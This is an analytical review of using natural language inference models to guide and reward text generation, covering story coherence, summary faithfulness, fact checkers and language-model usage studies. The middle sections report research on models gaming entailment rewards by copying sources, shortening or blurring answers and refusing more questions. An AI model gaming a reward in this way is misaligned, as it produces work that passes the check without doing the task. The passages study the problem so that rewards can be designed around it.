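| All four | 47% | 34% | +0.23 | −0.02 |

The NLI scorer made almost no difference to either fault it was meant to correct. The repetition scorer, which only detects similar words close together, did better on both. Some of its advantage on contradiction may be a halo effect, since people who prefer a text overall may also judge it more kindly on specific points.

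Holtzman and colleagues called the NLI scorer the weakest of the four and suggested two reasons. It was trained on SNLI and MNLI, which are very unlike hotel reviews, and its score could change only at the end of a sentence, whereas the system chose text word by word. The filter for GPT-J avoided the second problem by scoring finished sentences. It also used a newer NLI model, a firm cutoff instead of a weighted score, and a different language model, so we can't tell from the two studies which change made the difference.

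Holtzman and colleagues' relevance scorer also had little effect on its own in 2018, so a guide may not work even if it targets the right property. The scorer learned to tell a text's true continuation from a random one, which is much easier than noticing that a remark about a professor's musical talent is out of place.

### A label for having no relation

In Mersinias and Mahowald's results, the best label to aim for was neutral. This is odd because coherence depends on sentences being related, while the neutral label is defined by the absence of a relation.

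This limits how much a guide can achieve by favoring neutral sentences. If a story opens with two dogs running through a field, both "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "Interest rates rose in March" are neutral. A guide that maximizes the neutral probability won't reliably score the first higher, and may even favor the second, because a statement about interest rates can't follow from or conflict with one about dogs. It makes more sense to use the label to reject sentences that clearly repeat or contradict the text, and to leave the choice among the rest to the language model or another guide.

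A study of chatbots offers further evidence that a neutral label alone carries little information. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) tested whether NLI labels matched people's ratings of how varied a set of possible replies to the same message was. On two datasets, the ratings had correlations of −0.48 and −0.65 with the number of entailments between replies, and 0.26 and 0.46 with the number of contradictions. The correlations with the number of neutral pairs were close to zero, at 0.05 and −0.08.

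The neutral label also covers more than one situation. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) distinguishes pairs where an annotator sees no strong reason for either of the other labels from pairs where there are strong reasons for both. Both kinds are labelled neutral, though the second might well deserve a veto. Models can also have trouble applying the label consistently. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), GPT-4 wrote hypotheses for sentences from mathematical texts and later labelled 41.4% of its own neutral pairs as entailments.

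Other researchers have preferred entailed replies to neutral ones. *Improving Contextual Coherence in Variational Personalized and Empathetic Dialogue Agents* (2022) scores a chatbot reply by adding a point for each earlier line that entails it, subtracting one for each that contradicts it, and giving nothing for neutral lines. After "I have two cats", the reply "I have a cat" therefore scores higher than "One is orange".

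Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, found that people rated neutral replies lower than contradictory ones. But they had redefined the labels. In their training data of 1.1 million pairs, "entailment" meant the reply that a person actually gave, and "neutral" meant a line from another conversation or a stock answer such as "I don't know", so their classifier in effect detected relevant replies. It matched human ratings only about half the time, but the approach makes sense because a guide meant to reward relevance needs labels that reflect relevance.

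### Newer tests of coherence

Nobody seems to have repeated the GPT-J experiment with a current model, but recent work on measuring coherence gives some idea of how much an NLI model would miss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, damaged 500 passages in nine ways and looked for a measure that reacts more strongly to the damage than to harmless paraphrasing. Contradiction was one of the nine. The others were reversed causes, broken transitions, drifting topics, shuffled sentences, shuffled words, repetition, and two kinds of foreign material mixed into the text.

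An NLI model tests for contradiction directly and for repetition through the entailment label, but it is much less useful for detecting other failures of coherence. For example, shuffling an essay's sentences leaves its statements unchanged, so if they could all be true before, they usually still can be. Sentences from an unrelated document would mostly be labeled neutral.

Liu and colleagues' measure uses the internal states of a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, when it is prompted to focus on the coherence and order of the ideas in a passage. It compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, so it can't be used directly to choose the next sentence. It distinguished all nine kinds of damage from paraphrasing, but some much more easily than others. In units of the normal variation between sets of human texts, paraphrasing scored 6, reversed causes 26, contradiction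 84, shuffled sentences 358 and mixing in other documents 1,082. Several older measures, including one based on how predictable the text is, couldn't distinguish contradictions from paraphrases. An NLI model could therefore still be useful alongside other measures, since contradiction is one of the faults they detect least well.

Liu and colleagues point out that newer language models can still write passages that are fluent sentence by sentence but contradict earlier claims or drift between topics. A neutral filter could therefore still catch some of these models' errors. It would miss other weaknesses, because an NLI model doesn't measure how predictable or cohesive a story is. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a comparison of human and model-written stories by Ilinykh and colleagues, who measured properties such as how consistently a story refers back to the same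 things, how long its characters stay in it and how its topic changes. The human stories were less predictable and more cohesive than the models' stories.

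## Support by a source: where entailment is closest to what is wanted

Someone who asks for a summary of a report wants every sentence of the summary to follow from the report. An answer that cites sources, or that a system composes from documents it has looked up, should likewise follow from those texts. In these tasks, a good claim is one that a given text states or implies, which is almost exactly what annotators mean by "entailment".

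Several difficulties that arise with stories also disappear. The source is fixed, so developers don't have to choose which earlier sentences to use as the premise. The neutral label becomes informative, because information that a summary adds to its document is neutral in NLI terms but still a fault, as Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues point out in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019). The same-scene convention also usually holds, since a summary and its article are about the same people and events. Goyal and Durrett (2020) adopt it deliberately in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, treating the events in the two texts as the same unless there is direct evidence that they aren't.

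### Support and truth

A claim can be true without support in the source. Roit and colleagues, who trained a summarizer with an entailment reward, describe an article that mentions a Kevin O'Malley without giving his job. The summary called him the Irish ambassador. The researchers accept that this was true but still count it as an error.

A source can also support a false claim. If an article gives the wrong number of casualties, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake, and a perfect NLI model will label the summary as entailed. A lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement needs this faithfulness even if the witness is lying. But someone asking about the dose of a drug wants the correct dose, so support from a source is useful to them only if the source is reliable.

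The two standards are easy to confuse because NLI has always allowed ordinary background knowledge. Under the PASCAL definition, a reader who knows O'Malley's job might reasonably infer it from his name. Tests of support are often stricter. One of the tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark for factual accuracy, instructs the model to answer only from the supplied document, without outside knowledge.

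### The prince who was expecting a baby

Falke and colleagues studied systems that summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One source sentence said that Prince George could soon be an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth in April, but the summary said that Prince George was due to give birth. Crowd workers checked a sample of 100 summaries from each of three systems and found mistakes in 8%, 25% and 26%. The system with the fewest mistakes also rephrased the least.

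The researchers tried to reduce these errors by reranking. They gave each candidate summary a score:

score = average, over the summary's sentences, of the highest entailment probability from any sentence in the article

It takes the highest probability because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average because every sentence in the summary needs support.

Crowd workers checked five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles. For 107 of the articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so a perfect guide could have chosen a correct one every time.

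A second test avoided the complications of scoring whole summaries. It used 373 triplets, each containing a source sentence, a correct summary sentence and an incorrect one about the same content. The NLI model only had to give the correct sentence a higher entailment probability than the incorrect one.

| NLI model | Benchmark accuracy | Incorrect summary ranked first | Incorrect sentence preferred in triplets |
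|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 86.4% (SNLI) | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| ESIM | 88.5% (SNLI) | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 70.3% (MNLI) | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Stacked encoders | 73.7% (MNLI) | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| BERT | 83.6% (MNLI) | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| Summarizer's own ranking | – | 42.1% | – |
| Random choice | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| People | – | – | 16.1% |

Only BERT clearly improved on the summarizer's own ranking. It replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one for 25 articles and did the reverse for 10. ESIM's figures were 23 and 20, a net gain of three articles. The researchers also tested ESIM on 100 new articles, with 100 candidate summaries for each, before they had the BERT model. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

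Falke and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy doesn't translate directly into better reranking. But among models tested on the same benchmark, the more accurate one always did better on the triplets. This didn't hold for whole summaries, where InferSent beat the stacked encoders despite its lower MNLI score. BERT scored about ten points higher than the stacked encoders on MNLI but only 1.4 points higher on the triplets, a gap that could easily be chance. So the benchmarks gave some idea of which model would do better on these tasks, but very little idea of how well it would do.

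For example, in one triplet, the source says that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary sentence says that the home "was built for inspection". All five models gave the incorrect sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, and only BERT gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Nearly every word of the incorrect sentence appears in the source, so it triggers the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in models trained on MNLI.

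### Smaller claims and more realistic mistakes

Later systems reduced the problem mainly by comparing smaller pieces of the source, splitting the output into smaller claims, and training on mistakes that text generators actually make.

Splitting the source into sentences makes the input look more like NLI training data. Falke and colleagues already did this, so it can't have been enough by itself. Also, when a claim combines facts from two sentences, neither sentence supports it alone. Roit and colleagues describe a 2022 method, SummaC, that compares blocks of sentences and combines the scores. But they give a whole article to an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, so splitting the source matters less for large models.

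Splitting the output helps because a sentence can be mostly right. Goyal and Durrett split each sentence into grammatical relations between pairs of words, such as a verb and its object. Their model estimates the probability that the source supports each relation, and the sentence's score is the average of these probabilities. The table applies this to the sentence about the Fraser home, using a simplified list of relations and invented probabilities.

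| Relation in the incorrect sentence | Probability of support |
|---|---|
| built – home | 0.98 |
| built – for inspection | 0.05 |
| built – a day after | 0.10 |
| a day after – passing | 0.95 |
| passing – sudden | 0.98 |
| **Average** | **0.61** |

If every relation in the correct sentence scored about 0.95, it would easily rank first. The method also identifies the error, which is that the source contains every word of the phrase but doesn't connect "built" with "inspection".

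Averaging makes the method too lenient with long sentences. If 19 relations score 1 and one scores 0, the average is still 0.95. Goyal and Durrett define a sentence as wrong if even one relation is unsupported, so the lowest score would be the natural one to use. They tried it, but found it too unstable.

To get realistic mistakes for training, the researchers had a program write ten paraphrases of each of 20,000 sentences. They labeled relations as supported if they appeared in the source or in a reference paraphrase. They labeled most new relations in the three lowest-ranked paraphrases as unsupported, because they assumed these paraphrases contained the most errors. When they checked 100 sentence pairs by hand, they agreed with 82% of the automatic labels.

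For comparison, they trained the same model on artificial mistakes, made by swapping words of the same type within a sentence. The table shows its accuracy on four test sets.

| Training data | Swapped words | Real paraphrasing errors | Synonyms | Added content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 98.5% | 71.6% | 29.6% | 80.0% |
| Real paraphrasing errors | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| Real errors plus synonyms and added content | 92.4% | 87.8% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

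The model trained on swapped words was nearly perfect on errors of that kind. On the paraphrasing program's errors, it scored slightly below the 72.7% it would have reached by labeling every relation as supported. It also rejected most synonyms, so using it as a guide would have discouraged rephrasing. A high score on artificial errors was therefore no evidence that the model could check generated text.

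### How good checkers are now

Unsupported claims are still common. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which tests how faithfully models summarize documents. Hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% across the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so newer models aren't reliably more faithful.

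The main public test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets where people judged whether a document supports a claim. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Guessing scores 50%. The 2025 results in the table come from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the 2026 results come from Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore.

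| Checker | Kind | Year of result | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Trained checker | 2025 | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General language model | 2025 | 77.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained checker | 2025 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | General language model | 2025 | 77.6% |
| nimble-v4-max | Model that answers set questions with probabilities | 2026 | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | Combination of three models | 2026 | 79.5% |
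| Unnamed frontier model | General language model | 2026 | 79.6% (on a sample) |

In both years, the best specialised checkers and the general models were about equally accurate. GauntletScore scored 80.0% on the same sample as the frontier model, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The main advantage of a small checker is its lower cost. Pham and colleagues, who study rewards for supported answers, note that small checkers are cheap enough to score every sentence during training.

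A gain of about two points in a year is small, given how much language models improved in other ways. Errors or ambiguity in the human labels may be part of the reason. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, the 2025 checkers in the table scored between 59.2% and 60.9%, and the six leading published systems of November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. If better models don't score higher on a dataset, its labels may be hard for anyone to predict.

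*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports a result more favourable to NLI models. The researchers made answers less and less accurate and checked whether each method's scores fell accordingly. Language models prompted to act as judges generally did worse than the other methods. Using an openly available language model to split answers into sentences and an NLI model to classify them was an attractive alternative to a pipeline built on GPT-4o mini. At least one of the judges had only four billion parameters, so the result may not apply to frontier models.

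Hobbs and Hinson also provide evidence on the value of splitting claims. GauntletScore has at least two models check each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while the better of its two cheaper models caught 21 when it read each summary as a whole. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that this model got wrong, eight of them because GauntletScore read the summary one sentence at a time.

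On claims from Wikipedia, the same strictness led GauntletScore to accept only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the single model. In a sample of its errors, it had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how often a checker's warnings are wrong. RAGTruth, the largest of the 11 datasets, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore's published rates imply that it accepts 84.9% of the supported claims and flags 90.8% of the unsupported ones. That makes about 2,280 false warnings and 1,150 correct ones, so only about a third of its warnings are correct. Almost half of the single model's warnings are correct, although its balanced accuracy is lower (85.8% against 87.8%). A developer who deletes every flagged claim would lose about twice as many supported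 claims with GauntletScore as with the single model.

### Rewarding a summarizer for entailment

Roit and colleagues trained their summarizer on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Human raters found only 23.6% of these reference summaries fully supported, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

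The table compares ordinary training, training only on examples that an NLI model accepts, and the two main versions with the entailment reward. A lower α means a weaker pull towards the original summarizer. The two versions also differed in how randomly they chose words.

| | Ordinary training | Filtered examples | Reward, α = 0.2 | Reward, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the NLI model | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
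| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers what matters, according to people | 61.6% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 34.3% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

This is some of the best evidence for NLI as a guide. The share of summaries that people judged fully supported doubled, and the summaries also improved on two qualities that the reward didn't measure. Using the NLI model as a reward worked far better than using it to filter the training examples.

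The NLI model still accepted many more summaries than people did. One reason is that Roit and colleagues told raters to answer "no" for even a slight deviation from the source. Another is that training can't remove errors that the reward model doesn't detect. In 39 of 100 summaries from the α = 0.1 version, most raters found something unsupported. In 28 of these, the problem was a small addition such as a name, a number or O'Malley's job title. The NLI model had accepted most of these additions, possibly because it relied on facts it had learned in training. If so, its scores partly reflected whether the additions were true, rather than whether the source supported them.

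The summaries became better supported partly because they said less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the NLI model's label had changed during training, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27, the summarizer had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime for which two people were arrested. In 13, the wording had become vaguer. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". This did little harm in one-sentence news summaries, and raters more often thought that the shorter versions covered what mattered. But when the researchers trained a much smaller summarizer, with 220 million parameters, its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries.

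### When copying is the easiest way to be supported

The cost was much larger in Pham and colleagues' experiments, which used longer answers based on retrieved passages. Their reward, the share of supported sentences, can be written as

reward = *a* + ρ × (*c* − *a*)

where *a* is the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, *c* is the same share for sentences it copies from the passages, and ρ is the proportion of sentences that it copies. Suppose, to take invented figures, that *a* is 88% and *c* is 97%. Raising the copied proportion from 30% to 90% increases the reward from 0.907 to 0.961, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

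Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of copied words also rose, from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of expected short answers that appeared in the text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

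The usual remedies made the model refuse to answer more questions. A penalty for moving away from the original model, similar to the one Roit and colleagues used, kept copying at its original level but raised refusals from 6.1% to 14.7%. With a direct penalty for copying, the model refused to answer 64.5% of questions.

Their own solution gives credit to a sentence only if it passes three tests:

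- The model didn't copy most of it from the passages.
- The question alone doesn't support it. "The song was released" fails this test if the question is about a song, because it tells the reader nothing.
- The passages support it.

Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. The second and third tests use the same checker, but the second rejects a sentence if the question entails it, while the third accepts a sentence if its premise entails it.

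The researchers tried this on all 20 combinations of four models and five datasets. The median change was a 38% fall in the error rate of the models' own sentences and a 46% rise in the number of supported sentences they wrote themselves. Human annotators found fewer unsupported sentences in one set of answers, 24.8% compared with 33.2% for the original model. Two language models acting as judges rated the answers about as good overall as the original model's. The main drawback was that the trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer, and in those cases a judge preferred the original model's refusal.

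### A reward for each step of reasoning

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) apply entailment to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They found that models trained to reason often made more factual errors than similar models without that training. For example, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% on HaluEval-QA, where a model must choose the correct one of two answers, while its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8%. Li and Ng suspect this happens because the usual reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it even if some of its reasoning steps are false.

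Their reward gives each sentence of reasoning +1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. It adds the average of these to a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct and the four sentences before it are two entailments, a neutral sentence and a contradiction, the total is

1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 1.25

GRPO training normally makes every word of an above-average answer more likely. Li and Ng reverse this for sentences that the evidence contradicts, so a false step becomes less likely even if the final answer was right. They also reinforce entailed sentences in below-average answers.

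Neutral sentences are much less of a problem here than in a summary. Reasoning needs phrases such as "Wait", which no evidence could entail, and often includes ideas that are later rejected. Under this reward, a neutral sentence lowers the average but gets no separate penalty.

Li and Ng used 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and about 8,000 mathematics problems, which they trained on in the ordinary way. The table shows the results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

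| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0% | 83.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| HalluQA | 39.5% | 52.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.7% | 75.5% |

Much of this improvement, especially in mathematics, probably comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, so GRPO on the same data is a fairer comparison. Li and Ng's curves show their method ahead of GRPO on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, and ahead of a version that adds the entailment scores to the reward but doesn't adjust individual sentences. So adjusting individual sentences seems to have contributed to the improvement.

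The first three tests measure truth, whereas the reward measures support by the supplied evidence. The results therefore suggest that training a model to stay close to reliable sources can also make it more accurate when it has no source. The model could still easily earn +1 by restating the evidence. Li and Ng report that responses stayed about as long as with GRPO, which rules out the extreme shortening that Pham and colleagues saw, but doesn't rule out copying.

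### What else the reward needs

Rewarding a model for correct claims does not encourage it to make many of them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in long answers that a model writes from memory. Its rewards are therefore based on truth rather than support by a supplied source, but the same problem arises with either kind of reward.

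Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, split them into claims and check the claims against Wikipedia. The important claims that pass become a checklist of about 11 facts per question. During training, another model labels each fact as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. This is close to NLI with the usual direction reversed, with the answer as the premise and each fact as a hypothesis. Entailment then shows how much the answer covers rather than whether its claims are justified.

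The full reward has six parts, each of which guards against a different failure.

| Part of the reward | What it measures | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Average estimated probability that the answer's claims are true | Inventing facts that the checklist doesn't cover |
| Recall | Share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly | Saying very little in order to be safe |
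| Precision | Share of the checklist facts it addresses that it gets right | Covering a topic but getting the facts wrong |
| General preference | Score from a model trained on human preferences | Correct but unreadable or unhelpful text |
| Format | −1 if the reasoning and answer aren't in their proper places | Output that a program can't split into reasoning and answer |
| Length penalty | 0 up to 850 tokens, then falling steadily to −1 at 2,048 | Padding, which the recall reward would otherwise encourage |

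The researchers tested different weights for the first three parts on Qwen2.5-14B. The next table gives recall and precision on a test called LongWiki. Recall is the number of supported facts in an answer divided by 32, capped at 1, and precision is the share of the answer's facts that are supported. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on another test, LongFact.

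| Factual rewards used | Recall | Precision | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Recall and precision only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| All three, with half the weight on truthfulness | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

With the truthfulness reward alone, the model made far fewer false claims but also stated far fewer facts, and GPT-4.1 usually preferred the original model's answers. With the checklist alone, coverage improved slightly but precision didn't. Using both together raised coverage and precision. On a harder test, however, GPT-4.1 preferred the checklist-only model's answers to the original's 81.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the combination. A judge that looks at whole answers may therefore prefer fuller ones even when they contain more errors.

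Li and colleagues didn't test the other three parts separately, but they explain why they added them. They usually started from a model with no instruction training, so there was no good earlier version to keep it close to. The preference reward stops the text from deteriorating in ways that the factual rewards don't measure, as the original summarizer did for Roit and colleagues. When they applied the method to a model that already had instruction training, they dropped the preference and format rewards, relied on a penalty for moving away from that model, and kept the length penalty. In the main experiment, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during training, mostly because longer answers covered more of the checklist.

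A system that searches for its own evidence needs further safeguards because it controls the premise as well as the hypothesis. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes one such system, an agent that answers medical questions. The agent is rewarded for a correct answer only if its claims reach a minimum level of entailment by the evidence. There is a separate reward for retrieving relevant evidence, and a small penalty for each search discourages the agent from collecting documents until something supports its claims. Retrieving nothing is also penalized. The relevance check matters because an NLI model receives only the claim and the passage paired with it, and has no information about passages the agent didn't retrieve.

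## What people use language models for, and how much of it an entailment judgment reaches

Entailment checks work well for summaries and answers drawn from supplied documents. Mersinias and Mahowald say that NLI captures only a fraction of use cases, which would be wrong if most requests to language models were of this kind. Neither they nor Nye and colleagues counted uses, but the companies that run chatbots have since published large studies of how people use them.

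### What the usage studies count

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a sample of conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of them.

OpenAI publishes newer figures based on a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month. A language model gives each message one of 23 labels, following the same instructions as in the 2025 study, and no person reads the messages. OpenAI then groups the labels into seven topics. Most of the shares in the table come from Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and the rough figure for seeking information comes from Southern (2026), *ChatGPT Data*. The last row combines two topics, and its share is what remains after the other rows.

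| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing (including editing, translation and summaries) | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | – | about 20% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, mathematics, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Self-expression, other and unknown | – | about 17% |

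The data cover only personal accounts and leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that they therefore probably understate business and technical use. At work, people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task as they are outside work, according to *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026).

In its June report on economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, sorted conversations into more than 30 types by the main thing Claude produced instead of by topic. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth. Yet The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%. Part of the gap may come from counting by output, since a conversation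 about a bug is a coding task even if it produces only an explanation.

The unit of counting matters just as much. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 exchanges, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, takes a single human prompt. Counting messages would therefore give the chat 13 times as much weight. Counting tokens, which reflect computing use, would change the weights again. Among work conversations, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many, so one app would count as much as roughly 15 explanations.

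Counts of chat messages also leave out agentic use, which is growing fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business purposes.

These studies show that people use language models for many things, but not how often an entailment judgment would help. Their categories mix requests that come with a text to check the answer against and requests that don't. "Seeking information", for example, could include both a question about an attached contract and a question that the model answers from memory.

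### What fits into a premise and a hypothesis

Nobody seems to have matched these categories to entailment judgments, so the mapping below is analysis rather than measurement. It uses invented examples and assumes an NLI model that never makes a mistake, because the question here is how much the three labels can cover at best.

In the 2025 ChatGPT data, according to the United Nations University, two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to modify, edit or translate the user's own text. If that proportion still holds, such requests make up about 14% of consumer messages. Suppose a user wants to make this email warmer: "The parts will probably arrive on Tuesday. Please don't book the engineer before then." Entailment can check the new version in both directions. Testing whether the original entails the edit would catch anything added, such as the certainty in "The parts will arrive on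 Tuesday", which drops the "probably". Testing whether the edit entails the original would catch anything lost, such as the request about the engineer.

But the unchanged email passes both checks perfectly, so a guide that used only these scores could not rank any rewrite above it. The checks don't measure warmth, because a curt sentence and a friendly one can have the same content. Some requests also require an edit that fails a check. A user who wants a shorter email expects to lose some content, and a user who asks to change Tuesday to Thursday wants an edit that contradicts the original.

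Anthropic rated how much each kind of output leaves to Claude's judgment. Translations scored near the bottom because the source text largely determines the answer, while apps, games and presentations scored near the top. An entailment judgment generally covers more of an output when a source text determines more of it. Calculations also scored low, but checking them takes arithmetic.

Practical advice is the largest topic in the ChatGPT data and a poor fit for entailment. Suppose a runner with a sore knee who can't train on Wednesdays asks for a plan for a 10-kilometre race. "Run for 20 minutes on Tuesday" is an instruction, so it isn't true or false, and NLI labels apply only after someone rewrites it as a statement such as "The plan includes a run on Tuesday." An NLI model could then flag a Wednesday run as contradicting the request. It could also check factual claims about knees against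 a medical source. But nearly every line of the plan would be neutral towards the request, whether the plan was good or would injure the runner. If the plan should have included advice to see a doctor but didn't, there is no sentence to label. A developer could write the missing advice as a hypothesis and test whether the plan entails it, but only after deciding that this runner needs it.

When a model answers questions from documents, an entailment judgment covers the central requirement, that the documents support the answer. It doesn't test whether the answer addresses the question. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop will take back faulty shoes after 40 days, and the shop's policy allows 30 days for ordinary returns and a year for faulty goods. The policy fully supports the answer "The shop accepts ordinary returns within 30 days", but that answer would lead the customer to give up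 a valid claim.

People who ask a language model for code need it to work. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of a list, and the model writes one that returns the middle item without sorting the list first. Given 3, 1 and 2, it returns 1 instead of 2. With the program as premise and "This function returns the median of any list" as hypothesis, a perfect judge would choose contradiction. But that label is correct because of how the program behaves, and running it on those three numbers reveals the error without comparing texts. An NLI model is better suited to the prose around the code. For instance, it could catch a model's claim to have added a check for empty lists when the record of changes shows none.

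Agents raise a further difficulty because they act as well as write. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the duplicate photos in a holiday folder. Entailment can help determine what the agent may do, since the instruction implies permission to delete duplicates in that folder but not to delete anything elsewhere. It can also help check the agent's final report against the log of its actions. But if the agent deletes every photo and reports having done so, the log entails the report even though the user has lost the photos. The instruction also leaves out the facts needed to judge whether two files are duplicates, whether the user can recover them and whether the agent should have asked first. Long tasks, which are becoming more common, give an agent more chances to go wrong in these ways. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who set at least one task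 that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

Some messages share a view or feeling without seeking information or action, a category OpenAI calls "expressing." If a user writes that their dog died this morning, the message entails the reply "Your dog is dead," but it would be a terrible response.

Entailment can check only part of what matters in each of these uses: editing, advice, answers from documents, code and agents' actions. The claim that NLI captures "only a fraction" is easier to defend if it means some parts of each task rather than a share of all tasks. The fraction can't be expressed as a single percentage, because someone would first have to choose what to count and then decide, for example, how much of an email's quality lies in its tone.

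### Can any standard become a hypothesis?

One could object that entailment covers every use after all. A developer can put the user's request and the model's reply together in the premise, and use "This reply does what the user asked" as the hypothesis. Other hypotheses could be "The new email is warmer than the old one" or "The agent's next action is safe". A judge that labelled such pairs perfectly would accept every good output and no others.

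This is logically correct, but the fact that premise and hypothesis are a universal format doesn't show that a model which does well on NLI benchmarks has a universal skill. For example, the premise "Ann picked the number 91" contradicts the hypothesis "Ann picked a prime number," because 91 is 7 times 13. The pair looks ordinary, but a person who labeled every pair in SNLI correctly could still get it wrong.

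Hypotheses about quality have the same problem. To judge "This plan is safe for a runner with a sore knee", the judge needs a little information from the plan and much more knowledge about knees. NLI has always allowed background knowledge, but the PASCAL organisers meant the kind that ordinary readers share. Once background knowledge includes medicine, programming and the user's unstated wishes, supplying it is harder than comparing the two texts.

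Other formats are just as flexible as NLI. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, recalls that McCann and colleagues proposed in 2018 to recast a wide range of language tasks, including inference, as question answering. Fitting a task into a format isn't enough to cover it. If it were, NLI and question answering would cover each other, and a good score on either would count as a good score on everything.

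The evidence also suggests that NLI models don't generalize far beyond the kind of text they were trained on. Welleck and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI, and it did poorly even on short statements from dialogue, which are much closer to SNLI's photo captions than a request and a reply are.

The objection is much stronger when the judge is a capable general model. Such a model may be able to answer some medical questions, read code and recognise a warm email, so it may well be able to judge whether a reply does what the user asked. If so, it can guide outputs in ways that an NLI model trained on captions can't. To decide whether to trust it, a developer would need to know how often it is right about this particular hypothesis on replies like the ones it will judge, rather than its MNLI score. The NLI wording probably adds little, since the developer could ask the model directly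 whether the reply did what the user wanted.

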